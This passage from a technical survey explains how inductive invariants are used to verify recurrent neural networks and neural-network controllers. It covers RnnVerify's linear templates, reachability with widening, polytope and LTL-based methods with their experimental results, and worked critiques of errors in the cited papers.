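RnnVerify gets its guesses from a template, a fixed form whose constants are left to be found:

α_l (t − 1) ≤ memory before step t ≤ α_u (t − 1)

The two constants are the slopes of the lower and upper limits. Jacoby and colleagues chose straight lines because most feedforward verifiers accept linear constraints. A limit that grew with the square of t might make it possible to prove more, but these tools typically can't process it.

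With one memory number, the tool finds the upper slope by binary search. If the one-step check returns SAT, the bound is too tight, and the tool raises the slope. If the bound is inductive but the snapshot query returns SAT, the bound is too loose, and the tool lowers the slope. The search stops when both queries return UNSAT, or when the remaining range is narrower than a chosen tolerance.

For the toy network, a search that begins with the range from −100 to 100 goes as follows:

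| Slope tried | One-step check | Largest output allowed at step 5 | Next range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | fails | – | 0 to 100 |
| 50 | succeeds | 203 | 0 to 50 |
| 25 | succeeds | 103 | 0 to 25 |
| 12.5 | succeeds | 53 | 0 to 12.5 |
| 6.25 | succeeds | 28 | 0 to 6.25 |
| 3.125 | succeeds | 15.5 | proof found |

Any slope of at least 3 and less than 3.25 would have worked. This range narrows as the forbidden output gets closer to what the network can produce.

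The template can also succeed where k-induction fails for every k. In the doubling network h′ = ReLU(2h + x), with inputs between −1 and 0, the only safe inductive invariant is h = 0. This corresponds to slopes of zero, the first value that a search over a symmetric range tries. The resulting proof holds at every step.

The same network shows that the binary search can move in the wrong direction. If the range had been −100 to 120, the first guess for the slope would have been 10. With a horizon of five, this guess fails the one-step check because a memory of 20 before step 3 can become 40, above the limit of 30. The search would then raise the slope and move away from the only answer. The search relies on the assumption that raising the slope is the right correction, which holds when the memory's weight on itself is at most 1. With a larger weight, a higher limit also lets the memory grow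 faster, so the check can become harder to pass.

An exact one-step check also avoids some of the losses of interval bounds. Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025), in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, give a small network with two inputs between 0 and 1 and the update

z′ = ReLU(z + ReLU(x₂ − x₁) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂))

The second inner term is never smaller than the first, so z stays at 0. Interval bounds ignore the relation between the two terms, so the upper bound on z rises by 1 at every step. Hosseini and colleagues use the example to show that an exact encoding of several steps removes this error. With the template, a slope of zero passes the one-step check because an exact verifier computes both terms from the same inputs. Encoding one copy of the update is therefore enough to bound z at every step.

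### Several memory numbers

When a layer has several memory numbers, each can affect all the others. Jacoby and colleagues illustrate this with a layer of two numbers, a and b:

- a′ = ReLU(a + b − x)
- b′ = ReLU(−a + b + 2x)

The input is again between −3 and 3, the output is a′ + b′, and the question is whether the output can reach 100 within three steps. Zero works as the lower slope for both numbers because a ReLU never gives a negative value, but the upper slopes are harder to find.

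They begin with slope 8 for a and slope 0 for b. The bound on a passes, because the new value is at most 8(t − 1) + 3, which is less than 8t. The bound on b fails, because b can be positive. They then raise the slope of b to 2 and write that this breaks the bound on a, but that doesn't follow from their numbers. With slopes 8 and 2, the new value of a is at most 10t − 7, which stays below 8t for all three steps. The new bound on b fails instead, because an input of 3 takes b from 0 to 6 in the first step, above its limit of 2.

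The smallest slope that works for b is 6. This correct bound on b does produce the intended difficulty, because it invalidates a bound on a that had looked safe. Before step 2, the bounds allow a = 8 and b = 6, and an input of −3 then makes the new a equal to 17, above its limit of 16.

The required slope for a follows from the one-step condition:

α_a (t − 1) + α_b (t − 1) + 3 ≤ α_a t, which simplifies to α_a ≥ α_b (t − 1) + 3

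With α_b = 6, this gives 3 at step 1, 9 at step 2 and 15 at step 3, so a slope of 15 covers three steps. The snapshot query then allows an output of at most 45, which proves that the network never reaches 100. The real maximum is 27, which occurs when all three inputs are 3.

For a horizon of T, the slope of a has to be 6T − 3, or 117 for 20 steps. No single slope works for all t. The pair of bounds is inductive only up to the chosen horizon, so a longer horizon needs a steeper bound, which gives a weaker result even though the check stays the same size.

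The same thing happens when one memory number feeds another in the next layer. An earlier draft by Jacoby and colleagues has a number u that follows the toy update and a second number w that sums the values of u, so w′ = ReLU(w + u′). They bound u with slope 3 and w with slope 9, for a horizon of five. Both bounds are true. The largest possible values of w after steps 1 to 5 are 3, 9, 18, 30 and 45, which stay within the limits of 9, 18, 27, 36 and 45.

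But the bound on w is not inductive. Before step 4 it allows w = 27, although the real maximum there is 18. Adding the largest possible u′ of 12 gives 39, which exceeds the limit of 36. To pass the check at step t, the bound needs a slope of at least 3t, so five steps need a slope of 15. If the output copies w and outputs of 60 or more are forbidden, the inductive bound allows 75, and the query is inconclusive even though the network never exceeds 45. The proof would need a tighter invariant than the template can express.

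### Calculating the slopes together

Trial and error is awkward when every slope depends on the others, so RnnVerify calculates them together with a mixed-integer linear program. The slopes are the unknowns, and the constraints require every bound to still hold after one step. For the two-number layer above, the constraints on the upper slopes are α_b ≥ 6 and α_a ≥ α_b (t − 1) + 3, for t = 1, 2 and 3. The solver minimises the sum of the upper slopes minus the sum of the lower slopes to keep the intervals narrow, and it returns α_a = 15 and α_b = 6.

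The program needs a set of constraints for each step up to the horizon, so it grows with the horizon. Jacoby and colleagues argue that this is still much easier than unrolling, because each program contains one layer rather than the whole network. For networks with several recurrent layers, RnnVerify works from the first layer to the last, using the bounds it has already proved. If the program became too large, one could include only some of the steps. The verifier still checks the resulting bounds, so a bad guess wastes time but can't cause a false proof.

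If the bounds are inductive but too loose to prove the property, the tool runs the program again with extra constraints. For example, if the first run gave slopes of 3 and 7, the tool would require a lower slope of at least 3 + ε and an upper slope of at most 7 − ε, where ε is a small positive number.

This strengthening can succeed only when the first solution is not optimal, for example because the tool found the slopes by trial and error. If two sets of slopes both pass the one-step check, the states that satisfy both sets of bounds also form an inductive invariant, because a step from such a state satisfies both sets too. This invariant fits the same template, with the lower of the two upper slopes and the higher of the two lower slopes for each memory number. One choice of slopes is therefore the tightest, and minimising the sum finds it, so if that choice doesn't prove the property,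 no other slopes will.

Jacoby and colleagues also describe such a trial-and-error search, which changes one slope at a time and doesn't need the program. In their experiments, each attempt took less computation, but the search tended to need more of them.

### Where straight lines fit badly

Many networks have a memory that fades, and the template handles them poorly. Consider

h′ = ReLU(0.5h + x), with −3 ≤ x ≤ 3

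Starting from 0, the memory can reach 3, 4.5, 5.25 and so on, but never more than 6. The slope must be at least 3, because a first input of 3 takes the memory from 0 to 3. A slope of 3 also passes at every later step, so it is the best choice. Before step 20, a bound with this slope allows a memory of 57.

Suppose the property is that the output stays below 10, which is true at every step. The snapshot query allows an output of at most 1.5(t − 1) + 3. This is 9 at step 5 and 10.5 at step 6, so the proof works for at most five steps. The constant bound h ≤ 6 is inductive and would prove the property for every horizon, but the template can't express it because the template's upper limit is always 0 at t = 1.

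Linear bounds fail more completely when the memory grows quickly. Take h′ = ReLU(2h + x) with inputs between −3 and 3, and suppose the guessed bound on the memory before step t is α(t − 1). Before step 2, this allows a memory of α, so the next value can be 2α + 3. The bound on that value is only 2α, so the one-step check rejects every slope α. It rejects even 7(t − 1), which correctly bounds the first three values, whose maximums are 3, 9 and 21.

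### The speaker-recognition experiments

Jacoby and colleagues tested RnnVerify on six networks they had trained to recognise 20 speakers. Each network takes inputs of 40 numbers and has one or two recurrent layers, with two to eight memory units per layer, followed by layers without memory. For 25 fixed inputs and every horizon from 2 to 20 steps, they checked whether changing each input number by up to 0.01 could alter the result at the last step. This gave 475 queries per network and 2,850 in total.

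RnnVerify proved 1,919 of the 2,850 queries, or 67%. The other 931 were inconclusive. The median query took 5.39 seconds, and the one-step checks accounted for 85% of the running time.

| Memory numbers in the two layers | Proved (of 475) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 0 | 475 | 100% |
| 2 and 2 | 475 | 100% |
| 4 and 0 | 336 | 71% |
| 4 and 2 | 329 | 69% |
| 4 and 4 | 240 | 51% |
| 8 and 0 | 64 | 13% |

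The width of a layer seems to matter more than total memory. Two layers of two numbers gave a proof every time, while one layer of four gave a proof in 71% of cases. The widest layer had by far the lowest proof rate. These results fit the fact that numbers in the same layer loosen each other's bounds, but six networks are too few to separate that effect from chance differences in training.

The method's clear advantage was speed. RnnVerify answered one query with a horizon of 180 steps in 2.5 seconds, while the unrolled version had not finished after 24 hours. But its answer may be inconclusive, and the method succeeded less often as the horizon grew. In the earlier draft, which used five inputs, it found proofs for the network with eight memory numbers on every input up to four steps and on none from five steps on. Jacoby and colleagues explain that the linear bounds keep rising with t while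 the real values typically do not, as in the fading memory above.

The proofs also establish less than the word "robust" suggests. Each query checks only whether the speaker with the second-highest score can overtake the winner. With 20 speakers, any of the other 18 could in principle win instead, so proving full robustness would take 19 comparisons.

This may explain part of the conflict between RnnVerify and the exact star method of Tran and colleagues. If they ran RnnVerify with its original queries, a counterexample in which a third speaker wins would not contradict its proof. This explanation is less convincing for why RnnVerify's answers stayed the same when Tran and colleagues allowed much larger input changes. They also counted 272 more proofs by RnnVerify than the original experiment did, perhaps because their random inputs were different.

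### Later uses of guessed bounds

Jacoby and colleagues planned to try richer invariants and to divide large networks into parts with fewer memory units. They left LSTMs and GRUs for later work. *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Amir, Schapira and Katz, 2021) presents whiRL 2.0, a tool from Katz's group that applies the binary search to networks without memory. It checks networks that control computer systems and also uses Marabou.

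The main example is Aurora, which sets how fast a computer sends data over the internet. Its network has 30 inputs (three measurements for each of the ten most recent decisions) and one hidden layer of 48 neurons. A positive output raises the sending rate and a negative output lowers it. The network receives information about the past only through the list of measurements, which shifts by one place at every step.

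Aurora should not lower its rate when conditions are excellent, but earlier work had shown that it sometimes does. whiRL 2.0 therefore searches for a bound on how much Aurora can lower its rate in such conditions. It fixes a narrow range of good measurements and uses Marabou to check whether the output can be at or below some negative number. If the result is SAT, it tries a lower number, and if it is UNSAT, a higher one. Within seconds, this search finds a value that the output always stays above under those conditions.

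A second search fixes the requirement and varies the inputs to find how severe congestion has to be before Aurora always lowers its rate. Amir and colleagues repeated this for several copies of Aurora they had trained on the same data to a similar average reward. Some copies reacted to the ratio between the highest and lowest recent congestion, and others to the absolute level of congestion. Controllers that perform similarly in training can therefore behave very differently on unfamiliar inputs.

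Amir and colleagues call these limits invariants, but the searches only bound a single decision for every input in a range and don't include a one-step check. This is enough here because the model of Aurora counts every state as initial, so there are no unreachable states to exclude. The results show that a binary search with a verifier can produce useful limits quickly, but not that the template method handles larger memories than before.

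whiRL 2.0 uses k-induction for properties that involve several decisions. With k = 2, it proved in a few seconds that Aurora eventually raises its rate if excellent conditions persist. The matching property for poor conditions needed k = 5 and about four and a half hours. The tool reduces the search by requiring successive lists of measurements to agree where they overlap.

*Reinfier and Reintrainer* (2024), which presents a competing tool, traces an error in the whiRL results for Aurora to an incorrectly encoded property and reports that the whiRL researchers confirmed the mistake. A solver's proof applies only to the formula it receives, so it doesn't show that the formula expresses the intended requirement.

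More recent work on recurrent networks has taken other approaches. Lin and Hong improve the bounds at selected time steps over a fixed horizon. Hosseini and colleagues seek invariants that hold at every time step, but they build the set by repeatedly applying the system's update rather than choosing a template first.

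## The view that the invariant should be computed from the reachable states

A template can succeed only if it includes a suitable invariant, and the linear template did not include one for the fading memory h′ = ReLU(0.5h + x). One can compute the invariant from the network's reachable states instead of guessing its form. The computation starts with the initial states, adds every state that a permitted step can lead to, and repeats until a round adds nothing new.

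### Growing a set until it closes

Let post(S) be the set of states that one permitted step can reach from S.

1. Let R₀ be the set of initial states.
2. Form Rₜ₊₁ by adding post(Rₜ) to Rₜ.
3. Stop when Rₜ₊₁ equals Rₜ.

A set that this procedure leaves unchanged is a *fixed point*. It contains the initial states and no permitted step leaves it, so it is an inductive invariant. It is also the smallest inductive invariant. Any inductive invariant J contains R₀, and if J contains Rₜ, it also contains post(Rₜ), because no step leaves J. So J contains every set in the sequence.

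If the smallest invariant contains an error state, that state is reachable and the system is unsafe. A search that uses exact sets and finishes therefore always gives a definite answer, and the same set can be used to decide every other safety property of the system.

The difficulty is that the search may never finish. Three networks with one memory number, all starting at 0, behave quite differently:

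| Update | Inputs | Largest memory after 1, 2, 3 and 4 steps | Does the set close? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(2h + x) | −1 to 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | after one step |
| ReLU(0.5h + x) | −3 to 3 | 3, 4.5, 5.25, 5.625 | never, but stays below 6 |
| ReLU(h + x) | −3 to 3 | 3, 6, 9, 12 | never, and has no limit |

*Widening* forces such a search to stop. The tool jumps to a much larger set instead of growing the set in small steps, then checks whether the larger set is closed under the transitions. A common version moves a rising bound to the next value on a prepared list, and drops the bound if the list runs out. *Abstract Interpretation of Fixpoint Iterators with Applications to Neural Networks* (Müller, Fischer and colleagues, 2021) describes widening as a standard technique for analysing programs with unbounded loops.

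Suppose the list contains 10 and 100. For the fading memory, the tool computes bounds of 3, 4.5 and 5.25, then jumps to 10. If the memory is at most 10, it is at most 8 after one step, so "h ≤ 10" is inductive. Applying the update again tightens the bound to 8, then 7, then 6.5. This correction is called *narrowing*, and the tool can stop it at any point because each of these bounds is also inductive. The bound of 8 proves that the output stays below 10 at every step, whereas the linear template proved this for only five steps.

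For the third network, an upper bound of 10 fails because h = 10 leads to 13, and a bound of 100 fails because h = 100 leads to 103. The tool then drops the upper bound and returns "h ≥ 0", which is true but useless. Widening also means that finding an error state in the enlarged set no longer gives a definite answer, because that state may be unreachable.

### What the sets should look like

When the memory holds several numbers, the tool needs a set shape that it can push through the update and compare with earlier sets. Müller and colleagues point out that these two requirements conflict. Boxes are quick to compare but too imprecise to be of practical use, partly because they grow when an update rotates the memory. Zonotopes, which have a centre and direction vectors whose coefficients range from −1 to 1, are more precise. But deciding exactly whether one zonotope lies inside another is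 co-NP-complete, and even the approximate tests become impractical above roughly 50 dimensions. Müller and colleagues designed a restricted zonotope whose containment test takes time proportional to p³ for p numbers, instead of p⁶.

The tool Craft analyses networks that repeat an update until the values settle and then output the result. Since only the settled values matter, Craft doesn't have to merge each new set of values with the earlier ones, which makes its bounds much tighter. A safety proof can't discard the earlier sets, because an error before the values settle still counts.

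The choice of variables in the set also matters. The hybrid zonotopes of Zhang and Xu describe only the controlled machine and leave out the networks' memory. If such a set stopped growing, that would prove nothing about later steps, because the same machine state with a different memory can lead to a state outside the set.

Another option is to fix the directions of the set's faces in advance and calculate only how far out each face must lie. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024) describes a 2021 technique of this kind, which uses mixed-integer programming to prove that a controller keeps a system in a safe region for unlimited time. This approach is close to the template view because a person still chooses the directions.

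### Shrinking a set from above

One can also start with the set of all conceivable states and repeatedly apply the update to the whole set. Suppose the fading memory can only hold numbers from 0 to 100. After one step it is at most 53, and over the next four steps the upper limit falls to 29.5, 17.75, 11.875 and 8.9375. The memory is therefore below 10 after five steps, wherever it started. If the output is also below 10 during the first few steps from the real initial state, it stays below 10 forever.

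This works for networks in which the effect of the initial state fades over time, but not for h′ = ReLU(h + x). That network can hold any value indefinitely when its inputs are zero, so the set never shrinks.

Another way to shrink is to start with the safe states and repeatedly delete every state from which a permitted step leaves the set. If the deletions stop, the remaining set is the largest safe inductive invariant, and the system is safe exactly when that set contains all the initial states. On the doubling network the deletions never stop, because each round halves the upper limit.

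A third method, *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)* (2022), applies to ReLU networks that model systems without external inputs. It finds a stable equilibrium, builds a small invariant region around it, and then adds the states that lead into that region within t steps. The enlarged region is still invariant because every state in it moves towards the original region. The system is safe if the enlarged region contains every initial state and no error state.

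### A network trained on a decision experiment

*Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Cognitive Tasks via Reachability Analysis* (Zhang, Shinn and colleagues, 2020) applies these ideas to a network from neuroscience. The network imitates an experiment in which a person or animal watches dots that move randomly but drift left or right on average, then reports the direction by looking to one side. Researchers train networks on this task to study how brains make decisions.

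The network has seven memory numbers and runs for 110 steps: ten of waiting, 50 of watching and 50 of responding. One input carries the noisy evidence and the other switches from 0 to 1 when the response phase begins. The network has made a choice if its last ten outputs are all at least 0.5 or all at most −0.5. Zhang and colleagues checked two properties:

- If the evidence at every watching step lies in a given range on one side of zero, the network chooses that side.
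- A single strong piece of contrary evidence, at one of the first four watching steps, doesn't change the choice.

Their method describes the reachable memories as a collection of convex polytopes, which are shapes with flat faces. For each polytope, it uses a mixed-integer program to list the combinations of active and inactive ReLUs that can occur. It then cuts the polytope into one piece per combination and maps each piece exactly.

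In the two-neuron example, the first old memory value lies between 0.1 and 0.2, the second lies between 1.0 and 1.2, and the input lies between −1 and 1. With the given weights, the first ReLU can be inactive only for inputs of at most −0.05, and the second only for inputs of at least 0.5. They can't both be inactive, so the polytope splits into three pieces rather than four.

Such splits can produce exponentially many pieces when repeated over 100 steps. Zhang and colleagues first try interval bounds, which are quick and sometimes sufficient. They also test two ways to limit the number of pieces.

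The first is counterexample-guided abstraction refinement. Once there are more than 50 polytopes, the tool merges those that came from the same parent. If a merged polytope overlaps the forbidden outputs, the tool returns to the exact polytopes from the step where merging began and continues from there. This eventually finishes because the number of exact polytopes is finite.

The second is to look for an invariant. Starting from a polytope P₀, the tool computes its successors Q₀. If Q₀ lies inside P₀, the search ends. Otherwise the tool forms a larger polytope that contains both and tries again, until it finds an invariant or the polytope becomes unsafe. After a failure, it takes the exact successors and starts a new search one step later.

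The way the tool enlarges the polytope affects both precision and whether the search ends. The tightest choice is the convex hull, the smallest convex shape around both sets, but it is slow to compute and the search may never end. Standard widening guarantees that the search ends but can be too coarse. Zhang and colleagues chose a compromise in which they keep the directions of P₀'s faces, push each face outward until it includes the new corners, and intersect the result with the smallest box that contains both sets. The search may still never end with this method. On the fading memory, for example, it would produce the same sequence of 3, 4.5, 5.25 and so on.

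An invariant holds only under the input assumption of one phase, so for the watching phase the tool uses interval bounds to estimate whether every memory in the candidate set would still lead to the right response.

They checked the first property on 30 ranges of evidence, with a limit of 100 minutes each. They compared their methods with NNV, a tool that uses star sets either exactly or merged into boxes. The table gives the number of ranges solved, including three where the tools found a violation.

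| Method | Easy (19) | Hard, positive evidence (8) | Hard, negative evidence (3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polytopes and intervals | 19 | 4 | 0 |
| The same with merging and refinement | 19 | 7 | 0 |
| The same with invariants | 19 | 8 | 0 |
| Star sets, exact | 16 | 0 | 3 |
| Star sets, merged into boxes | 19 | 3 | 3 |

Invariants helped where the number of polytopes was the obstacle. On the hard positive ranges, they reduced the average time from 3,105 to 1,134 seconds. On the negative ranges, the polytopes themselves became too complicated, with about 100,000 faces within 15 steps. Star sets don't store the faces, and NNV solved these cases in half a second. But testing whether one star set contains another requires converting them to polytopes, so star sets can't simply replace polytopes in a search for invariants.

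The second property was harder. Of 48 cases, the invariant method solved 23, averaging 804 seconds per solved case, and exact star sets solved 29, averaging 30 seconds. The paper also reports that each method solved four cases the other did not, which is inconsistent with totals that differ by six.

Zhang and colleagues also tried Spacer, a general-purpose model checker that works backwards from the error states. It solved variants of the first property but took over 20 hours, mainly because it uses exact arithmetic.

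The experiment lasts only 110 steps, so the invariants in this study mostly reduced the work of verifying a fixed number of steps. They did not extend the guarantee to unlimited running time, which is the usual reason for wanting an invariant.

### Working backwards from the property

Hosseini and Lomuscio (2023), in *Bounded and Unbounded Verification of RNN-Based Agents in Non-deterministic Environments*, aimed for unlimited time in a closed loop. The environment starts in a set C of acceptable states, and the question is whether it can ever leave C. Their algorithm starts from C and goes through the network from the last layer to the first:

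1. Use C as the set of permitted values for the last layer.
2. For a recurrent layer, find the inputs from the layer below that keep its memory in its permitted set, whatever value in that set the memory has now. Add the initial values of the layer below.
3. Repeat this for each layer down to the first. For layers without memory, simply find the inputs that give permitted outputs.
4. Calculate every action the network can take when it observes a state in C and its memory lies in the permitted sets.
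5. Check that none of these actions takes the environment from a state in C to a state outside it.

Soundness follows by induction. If step 5 succeeds, the environment is still in C after one step, so the same reasoning covers every later step. The amount of computation doesn't grow with the number of time steps.

However, this requires step 4 to include every action the network could ever take. Hosseini and Lomuscio call that straightforward to show, but their printed algorithm omits a necessary check. It works down through the layers to compute a set of observations that keep the memory within its limits, but it never tests whether the observations from C belong to that set.

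For example, suppose the network's memory and action are both h′ = ReLU(h + s), where s is the environment's state, and C is the set of states from 0 to 1. After action a, the environment moves to 1 + ReLU(a − 2). The algorithm takes 0 to 1 as the permitted memory values and computes that actions are at most 2. Since any such action moves the environment to state 1, the algorithm reports that the system is safe. But starting from s = 1 and h = 0, the actions are 1, 2 and 3, and the third moves the environment to state 2. The missing check would have revealed the error, because only observations of 0 or less keep every memory value from 0 to 1 within that range.

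A second limitation, even with that check added, is that step 5 uses C itself, with no way to strengthen it. A property such as "the cart stays within one metre of the centre" would fail, because C then includes a cart at the edge that is moving outwards at high speed. The paper, a short conference abstract, contains no experiments.

### Agents with memory in an uncertain environment

In 2025, Hosseini and Lomuscio, joined by Paoletti, replaced the backward method with searches that start from the states. Their framework covers several networks that act in a shared environment. Each network has its own memory and may observe only part of the environment. The environment can respond to the same actions in more than one way, for example because of wind. A state consists of the environment's state and the memories of all the networks. Every part must be piecewise linear, so they approximate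 any sines and cosines in the physics with piecewise linear functions.

Hosseini and colleagues express properties in linear temporal logic, which combines conditions on the environment with words such as "next", "always", "eventually" and "until". An exact method can in principle decide a *bounded* property, which concerns a fixed number of steps. No algorithm can decide every *unbounded* property, which concerns the whole future, so the tool must sometimes return "unknown".

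#### Bounded properties

The fastest method, bound propagation through time, carries a box forward from step to step. At the end it checks whether the box satisfies the property c·x ≤ d.

The printed test checks this at only two corners of the box, where the numbers are all at their lower bounds or all at their upper bounds. This is not enough if c has both positive and negative entries. Suppose the property is x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0.5 and both numbers range from 0 to 1. The corners (0, 0) and (1, 1) both give 0, but (1, 0) gives 1, which violates the property. A correct test uses the worst corner, taking the upper bound where the entry in c is positive and the lower bound where it is negative.

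If the boxes are too loose, the tool uses recursive mixed-integer linear programming (recursive MILP). This method describes the states at step t by constraints that refer to the states at step t − 1, and so on back to the initial states. The description is exact, and its number of variables grows in proportion to t. It needs only one copy of each network per step, unlike RNSVerify, which unrolls the network repeatedly. The solver may still need exponential time, because each undecided ReLU adds a choice between two cases.

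*Adaptive splitting* uses the boxes to remove some of those choices. The tool replaces a ReLU with its input if a box shows that the input is never negative, and with 0 if a box shows that the input is never positive.

The two-input network from the discussion of templates shows how the parts fit together. It starts at z = 0, its inputs lie between 0 and 1, and its update is

z′ = ReLU(z + ReLU(x₂ − x₁) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂))

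Boxes allow z to rise by 1 at every step, so they prove "z ≤ 2" after two steps but not after three.

Adaptive splitting removes the second inner ReLU, since x₁ + x₂ is never negative, and leaves two cases. If x₂ ≥ x₁, the amount added to z is (x₂ − x₁) − (x₁ + x₂) = −2x₁. If x₂ < x₁, it is −(x₁ + x₂). Neither amount can be positive, so z stays at 0. The exact set of reachable values is {0}, which closes after one step, while the boxes keep growing and never close.

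#### Properties about the whole future

Different kinds of evidence settle "always" and "eventually":

| Property | What proves it | What refutes it |
|---|---|---|
| The condition always holds | an inductive invariant | one violation within k steps |
| The condition eventually holds | every run reaches it within k steps | a run that avoids it forever |

One way to find a run that avoids a condition forever is to search for a *lasso*, a run that returns to an earlier state without meeting the condition and can then repeat the loop indefinitely. Another is to find an invariant that contains no state where the condition holds.

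The printed lasso algorithm computes the set of states the system can reach after each number of steps while avoiding the condition, and reports a lasso if two of these sets overlap. But an overlap shows only that some state is reachable at two different times, possibly by two different runs. Consider a counter that starts at 0 or 1 and rises by one at each step. After one step its possible values are 1 and 2, which overlap with the starting values, so the algorithm would report that the counter can avoid 10 forever, even though every run reaches 10. A correct search must require a single run to visit the same state twice.

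#### Minimal and maximal invariants

For "always" properties, Hosseini and colleagues grow one set and shrink another in the same loop. Let Iₜ be the states reachable in exactly t steps from the initial states, and Mₜ the states reachable in exactly t steps from any state at all. For t = 1, 2 and so on, up to a chosen depth, the algorithm makes three tests:

1. If Iₜ contains a violation, return "false".
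2. If every state in Mₜ₋₁ satisfies the property, return "true".
3. If every state in Iₜ already appeared in one of I₀, …, Iₜ₋₁, return "true".

If no test succeeds by the chosen depth, the answer is "unknown".

When the third test succeeds, the union of I₀, …, Iₜ₋₁ is the *minimal* invariant. No step leaves this union. Applying one step to each of its sets gives I₁, …, Iₜ. All of these except Iₜ are already part of the union, and Iₜ lies inside it because the test succeeded.

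The second test finds what Hosseini and colleagues call the *maximal* invariant, the union of I₀, …, Iₜ₋₁ and Mₜ₋₁. M₀ contains every state, so M₁ lies inside M₀. Applying the same number of steps to both sides shows that each later M lies inside the one before. One step from this union leads to I₁, …, Iₜ and Mₜ. Since the initial states belong to M₀, Iₜ lies inside Mₜ, and Mₜ lies inside Mₜ₋₁. So again no step leaves the union. ∎

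The word "maximal" is misleading, because larger safe invariants can exist. With the fading memory and a range of 0 to 100, the second test first succeeds at the bound 8.9375, but the set of all values below 10 is also a safe inductive invariant.

The proof shows that both sets are inductive. Safety also requires the initial states to satisfy the property, but the printed algorithm never tests I₀ itself. It could therefore wrongly return "true" when an initial violation disappears after one step. Checking I₀ against the property before the loop fixes this.

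Neither search can replace the other. In the example network, the growing set closes immediately, but the shrinking set never gets smaller, because two zero inputs leave any z unchanged. For the fading memory, the growing set never closes, but the shrinking set gives a proof after a few rounds.

The third test is also hard to carry out exactly because it requires *every* new state to match *some* earlier state, whereas a mixed-integer program only searches for a single solution. Hosseini and colleagues don't explain how they encode the test.

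#### Results for bounded properties

Hosseini and colleagues tested the framework on simulated tasks from Gymnasium and PettingZoo, two libraries for training agents, and limited each query to 10,000 seconds.

In Lunar Lander, a network with two recurrent layers of 32 numbers steers a spacecraft in wind. The property limits its tilt after exactly t steps. The table shows the range of times for three different limits:

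| Steps | RNSVerify | Recursive MILP alone | With boxes and adaptive splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22–25 s | 6–7 s | 0.1 s or less |
| 5 | 7,972–8,649 s | 78–84 s | 50–56 s |
| 10 | over 10,000 s | 1,392–2,241 s | 396–553 s |

The paper describes the last improvement as about an order of magnitude, but at ten steps the combined method is only about four times as fast as recursive MILP alone. The difference from RNSVerify is much larger, about 150-fold or more at five steps. Boxes alone settled the queries for one and two steps, only one of the three queries for three steps, and none after that.

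The multi-agent task is Simple Spread, in which two or four agents try to cover the same number of landmarks. Each network has two recurrent layers of eight numbers. Two properties were checked, both within a limited number of steps: that the first agent reaches a landmark and stays there, and that it keeps coming back to a landmark. For both group sizes, one property held and the other failed. According to the printed formulas, "reaches and stays" held, but that can't be right, because it implies the property that failed. The order of the descriptions in the text suggests that the two formulas were swapped, and that the agent keeps returning but need not stay. The running time grew almost exponentially with the number of steps.

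#### Results for unbounded properties

In the "eventually" task, the network has to swing a pendulum upright. Hosseini and colleagues tested three networks, with one layer of 10 or 20 memory numbers or two layers of 10, against four definitions of "upright", searching up to 20 steps. Boxes alone settled none of the 12 queries, and three of them reached the time limit. Because the pendulum's starting position is uncertain, there are many initial states, so some of the reported lasso violations may be false if the program uses the printed overlap test.

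The "always" task is Cart Pole, in which a cart moves left and right to balance a pole. The property requires the cart to stay within 1 unit of the centre and the pole's angle to stay at or below a limit ε. As printed, the formula limits the angle in only one direction, so a pole falling the other way would not violate it. The search depth was at most nine.

The network with 16 memory numbers failed for all four values of ε, and the tool found each violation in under three seconds. For the network with two layers of 16, the tool reported a proof for every ε, in 5 to 12 seconds. For the network with 32 numbers in one layer, it reported a proof for the strictest limit, π/40, in 41 seconds. It timed out on two of the three wider limits and ran for 7,571 seconds on the other without producing an invariant.

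The results for the 32-number network contradict each other, because a pole that never exceeds π/40 never exceeds a wider limit either. The reported proof also used the minimal invariant, which depends only on the system, not on ε. Once the tool found that set at depth three, it should have been able to use it to settle the other three queries.

Three of the four proofs for the two-layer network are also doubtful. The table reports maximal invariants at depth one, where the printed test checks whether every possible state satisfies the property. Many states violate the property, because the cart's position can range from −4.8 to 4.8. The program may have started from a smaller set of states than the paper describes. Publishing the invariants would help settle the doubt, because anyone could run the one-step check on them without repeating the search.

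## The view that people should supply the invariant and tools should check it

Checking an invariant takes a single step, but searching for one may never end. Some researchers therefore leave the search to a person who understands the system, and automate only the check. Most of them study controllers whose networks have no memory of their own.

### How a closed loop supplies the state

A network that balances a pendulum might read the pendulum's angle and speed and output a push. The network stores nothing between decisions, but each push changes the pendulum's motion and therefore the network's next input, so each decision affects later ones through the pendulum.

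Sidrane, Maleki and colleagues (2021), in *OVERT*, write such a loop as

s′ = f(s, c(s))

where s is the state of the environment, c the network and f the physics. Together with a set of initial states, this is a transition system. The network's output is not part of the state, because the network calculates it afresh from s at every step. If the environment is uncertain, a relation Env(s, a, s′) replaces f, and the same state and action can have several successors. The one-step condition for a candidate I is then

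I(s) and a = c(s) and Env(s, a, s′) ⇒ I(s′)

*OVERT* proves properties only up to a fixed horizon. Other tools check only one decision at a time. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) describes these single-decision tools as the most mature class of tools for trained controllers. With an invariant, such tools can contribute to a proof that covers all future steps.

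### What a person can contribute

Suppose a network controls a car that follows another car, and the property to verify is that the gap d stays above zero. This property is not inductive, because a car one metre behind and closing at 30 metres per second satisfies it and then crashes. Any driver knows that the gap has to exceed the stopping distance. If v is the closing speed and B is the maximum braking deceleration, the strengthened condition is d > v²/(2B). A search that starts from the network's weights would have to rediscover this condition.

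The same candidate can also serve many networks, because it describes the environment. After retraining a controller, an engineer only has to repeat the check.

### Why the combined check is hard

Zhou and Tripakis assume someone has supplied a candidate invariant and concentrate on the one-step condition, which combines a network with an environment. The existing tools each handled only one of the two.

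SMT solvers, which decide whether a formula with arithmetic has a solution, accept almost any description of the environment, but the network is too large for them. Feedforward verifiers can handle the network but accept only limited conditions on its inputs and outputs. Even a simple rule like x′ = x + 0.1a combines the network's input x with its output a, which the verifiers Zhou and Tripakis considered did not allow. Zhou and Tripakis also tried to add the environment to the network as extra layers, but these verifiers did not support the necessary operations, such as adding the network's input to its output. An uncertain environment was a further obstacle because a network gives only one output for each input.

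### The bridge predicate

Their solution is to put a condition between the two parts. This *bridge predicate*, written Bridge(s, a), describes pairs of states and actions. Two separate checks replace the combined one:

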